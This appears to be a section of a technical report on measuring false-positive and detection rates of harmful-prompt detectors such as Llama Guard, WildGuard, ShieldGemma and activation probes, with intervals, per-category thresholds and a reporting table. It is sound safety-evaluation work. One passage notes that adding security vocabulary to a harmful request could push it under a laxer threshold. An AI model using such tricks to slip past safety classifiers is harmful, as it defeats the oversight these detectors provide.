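| 0 of 250 | 0% | 0–1.5% | 0–2.4% |
| 0 of 25 | 0% | 0–13.7% | 0–21.3% |
| 3 of 25 | 12% | 2.5–31.2% | 1.1–39.8% |
| 0 of 7 | 0% | 0–41.0% | 0–57.5% |
| 7 of 7 | 100% | 59.0–100% | 42.5–100% |

The third row could apply to a real detector. Schwarz's detector for Mistral 7B flagged 3 of the 250 XSTest questions, which is 1.2%, with an interval from 0.2% to 3.5%. If all three questions were of the same type, the FPR for that type could be as high as 31%.

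A category needs 368 harmless prompts, with none flagged, to bring the upper end of its 95% interval down to 1%. The calibration example needed only 299 because a two-sided interval leaves just 2.5% above its upper end. XSTest has 25 questions of each type, which is enough to reveal a serious problem in one category but too few to show that a category's FPR is low.

### The worst of ten small groups

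The highest observed rate tends to exceed that category's true rate, because the category that comes out worst is often one where chance added false alarms. Suppose the true FPR is 20% in each of ten categories and an evaluator tests seven prompts in each. The highest of the ten observed rates will be 45% on average. With 70 prompts per category, it still averages 28%.

The main set of matched pairs has ten categories of seven harmless requests. Four of Schwarz's five detectors flagged all seven requests in their worst category. The fifth, for Qwen 2.5 32B, flagged six of seven (86%) in its worst category and 48 of the 70 harmless requests overall. If every category had the same true FPR of 69%, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of them reached six in seven. The 86% is therefore no evidence that this category is harder than the others. Schwarz reports the worst rate with its denominator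 but without an interval, because the usual interval for a single group doesn't account for choosing the highest of ten rates.

A bootstrap can account for this selection. Schwarz uses one to check whether the upper end of the worst category's interval is within the study's limit of 40%. The bootstrap resamples the seven requests in each category with replacement, records the highest of the ten rates, and repeats this many times.

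With groups this small, bootstrap intervals can be too narrow. If a detector flagged nothing, every redrawn sample would also contain no flags, and the interval would run from zero to zero. The exact interval for no flags in seven has an upper end of 41%, so under exact intervals even a detector that flagged nothing would have missed the 40% limit. The choice of interval made no difference for the five detectors, which were all far above the limit.

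The best solution is to have more prompts in each category. With enough prompts, an evaluator can also use half of them to identify the worst category and the other half to estimate its FPR, which removes the upward bias that comes from using the same prompts for both.

### Detection against different harmless sets

The choice of harmless prompts also changes the TPR a detector can reach at a given FPR. The table shows Llorente-Saguer's results for each collection of harmful requests. The first number in each cell is the TPR when the threshold flags 1% of the Alpaca instructions, and the second is the TPR when it flags 1% of the XSTest questions.

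| Detector | AdvBench | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-AUC direction, mean of 12 models | 0.867 / 0.941 | 0.596 / 0.769 | 0.650 / 0.807 |
| Latent Guard | 0.757 / 0.605 | 0.491 / 0.310 | 0.540 / 0.400 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.985 / 0.925 | 0.944 / 0.869 | 0.962 / 0.876 |
| WildGuard | 0.997 / 0.992 | 1.000 / 0.990 | 1.000 / 0.975 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.954 / 0.264 | 0.845 / 0.305 | 0.800 / 0.145 |

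Four of the detectors catch fewer harmful requests when the benign requests come from XSTest, as expected, because its questions sound alarming. The soft-AUC direction catches more, in line with its AUROCs, even though it was fitted on other Alpaca instructions. Sentence form may again be part of the reason, since XSTest contains many questions, unlike AdvBench and Alpaca. The XSTest figures are imprecise because 1% of its 250 questions is only two or three.

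Results on harmful requests should also be broken down. The probe's overall TPR is about 80%, but on the 300 requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench it catches only about 61% at a threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca.

The two numbers in each cell come from different thresholds, but an operator with one threshold needs both FPRs at that threshold. We can estimate them for ShieldGemma from the published figures. A threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca catches 95% of AdvBench's requests. With XSTest as the benign set, ShieldGemma catches only 26% of AdvBench's requests at a 1% FPR, and its AUROC is 0.856. If the ROC curve reached 95% before the FPR on XSTest had risen to about 14%, the AUROC would be higher than 0.856. The threshold that flags 1% of Alpaca must therefore flag at least about 14% of XSTest's safe questions. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, it would flag about half.

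*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger change for a different kind of score. The study applies a model's output step to the hidden states of a middle layer, which gives a rough prediction of the next token at each position in the prompt. It then measures the entropy, or uncertainty, of each prediction. The best score for two of the three models is the share of token-to-token steps on which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction is down for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and up for Gemma 7B. For example, the entropies 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2 fall on three of four steps, so the score in Llama would be 0.75.

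One study compared three collections of harmful prompts with harmless prompts from UltraChat and WildJailbreak, then repeated the comparison with JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, which resemble harmful requests.

| Model | Mean AUROC, UltraChat and WildJailbreak | Mean AUROC, JailbreakBench's harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

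In all three models, JailbreakBench's harmless prompts tended to score higher than the harmful ones. If the scores for each group followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of the harmful prompts in Llama would flag about 92% of these harmless ones.

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects a prompt's structure rather than whether it is harmful. They add that the drop doesn't imply more false alarms in ordinary use, where most harmless prompts are routine requests. That may be true of the pooled rate, but users who often write prompts like JailbreakBench's would still get a very high rate of false alarms.

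Evaluators also can't easily predict which harmless sets will be difficult to separate from harmful prompts. WildJailbreak's harmless prompts come from a dataset of adversarial prompts, yet in this study they were easier to separate from harmful ones than UltraChat's ordinary conversations. Evaluators should therefore test several harmless sets and report the false-positive rate for each.

### One threshold or one per category

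If false-positive rates differ between categories, an operator can set a separate threshold for each. Suppose there are two categories, everyday requests and security requests. Harmful requests score 3 on average in both, while harmless requests average 0 in the everyday category and 1.5 in the security category. All scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Thresholds | FPR, everyday | FPR, security | TPR, everyday | TPR, security |
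|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 for both | 1% | 20% | 75% | 75% |
| 3.83 for both | 0.01% | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| 2.33 for everyday, 3.83 for security | 1% | 1% | 75% | 20% |
| 2.89 for both | 0.2% | 8% | 54% | 54% |

With a single threshold of 2.33, the detector flags harmless security requests at 20 times the rate of harmless everyday ones. Using a separate threshold for each category brings both false-positive rates to 1%, but the detector then misses 80% of harmful security requests, compared with 25% of other harmful requests.

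Separate thresholds can also catch fewer harmful requests overall. If 90% of harmless requests are everyday ones, the last two rows of the table have the same pooled FPR of 1%. The single threshold of 2.89 catches 54% of all harmful requests, and the separate thresholds catch more only if fewer than about 38% of harmful requests concern security. When a detector is used for cyber-attacks, nearly all harmful requests concern security, so the separate thresholds would catch little more than 20% of them. An operator might still choose separate thresholds to avoid burdening legitimate security workers, but should report the loss in detection.

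As with the topic-specific thresholds for matched pairs, the system has to recognise each request's category. If it misclassifies 10% of harmless security requests as everyday ones, it applies the lower threshold to them, and the FPR for security rises from 1% to 2.9%. Someone could also add security vocabulary to a harmful everyday request so that the system applies the higher threshold.

Each threshold needs its own calibration data. A 1% limit on the FPR requires at least 299 harmless requests in every category. For 95% confidence in ten categories at once, the minimum rises to 528 per category, or 5,280 in total. Rare categories often have the highest FPR, and representative harmless requests for them are often the hardest to find.

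### A reporting table

The table below adds a third category, questions about medicines, to the opening example. All the figures are made up. For the last column, we assume that harmless traffic is 98.9% everyday requests, 1% security work and 0.1% questions about medicines.

| Category | Harmless prompts | Source | FPR (exact 95% interval) | TPR at the same threshold | Threshold rule | Expected false flags per million harmless requests |
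|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 9,000 | Random sample of traffic | 0.1% (0.05–0.19%) | 93% (186 of 200) | 0.1% FPR on separate everyday requests | 989 |
| Security work | 1,000 | Questions from network administrators | 40% (37–43%) | 90% (180 of 200) | Same threshold | 4,000 |
| Medicines | 25 | Questions from pharmacists | 0% (0–13.7%) | No harmful requests tested | Same threshold | 0–137 |

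Security work makes up 1% of this traffic but produces about 80% of the false flags. One reason is that the operator set the threshold using only everyday requests. For medicines, the table gives a range because the detector flagged none of the 25 prompts, and 25 is too few to rule out an FPR of 13.7%. If the operator tested another 343 medicine questions and the detector flagged none of them, the upper end of the range would fall to 1%, or ten false flags per million requests of all kinds.
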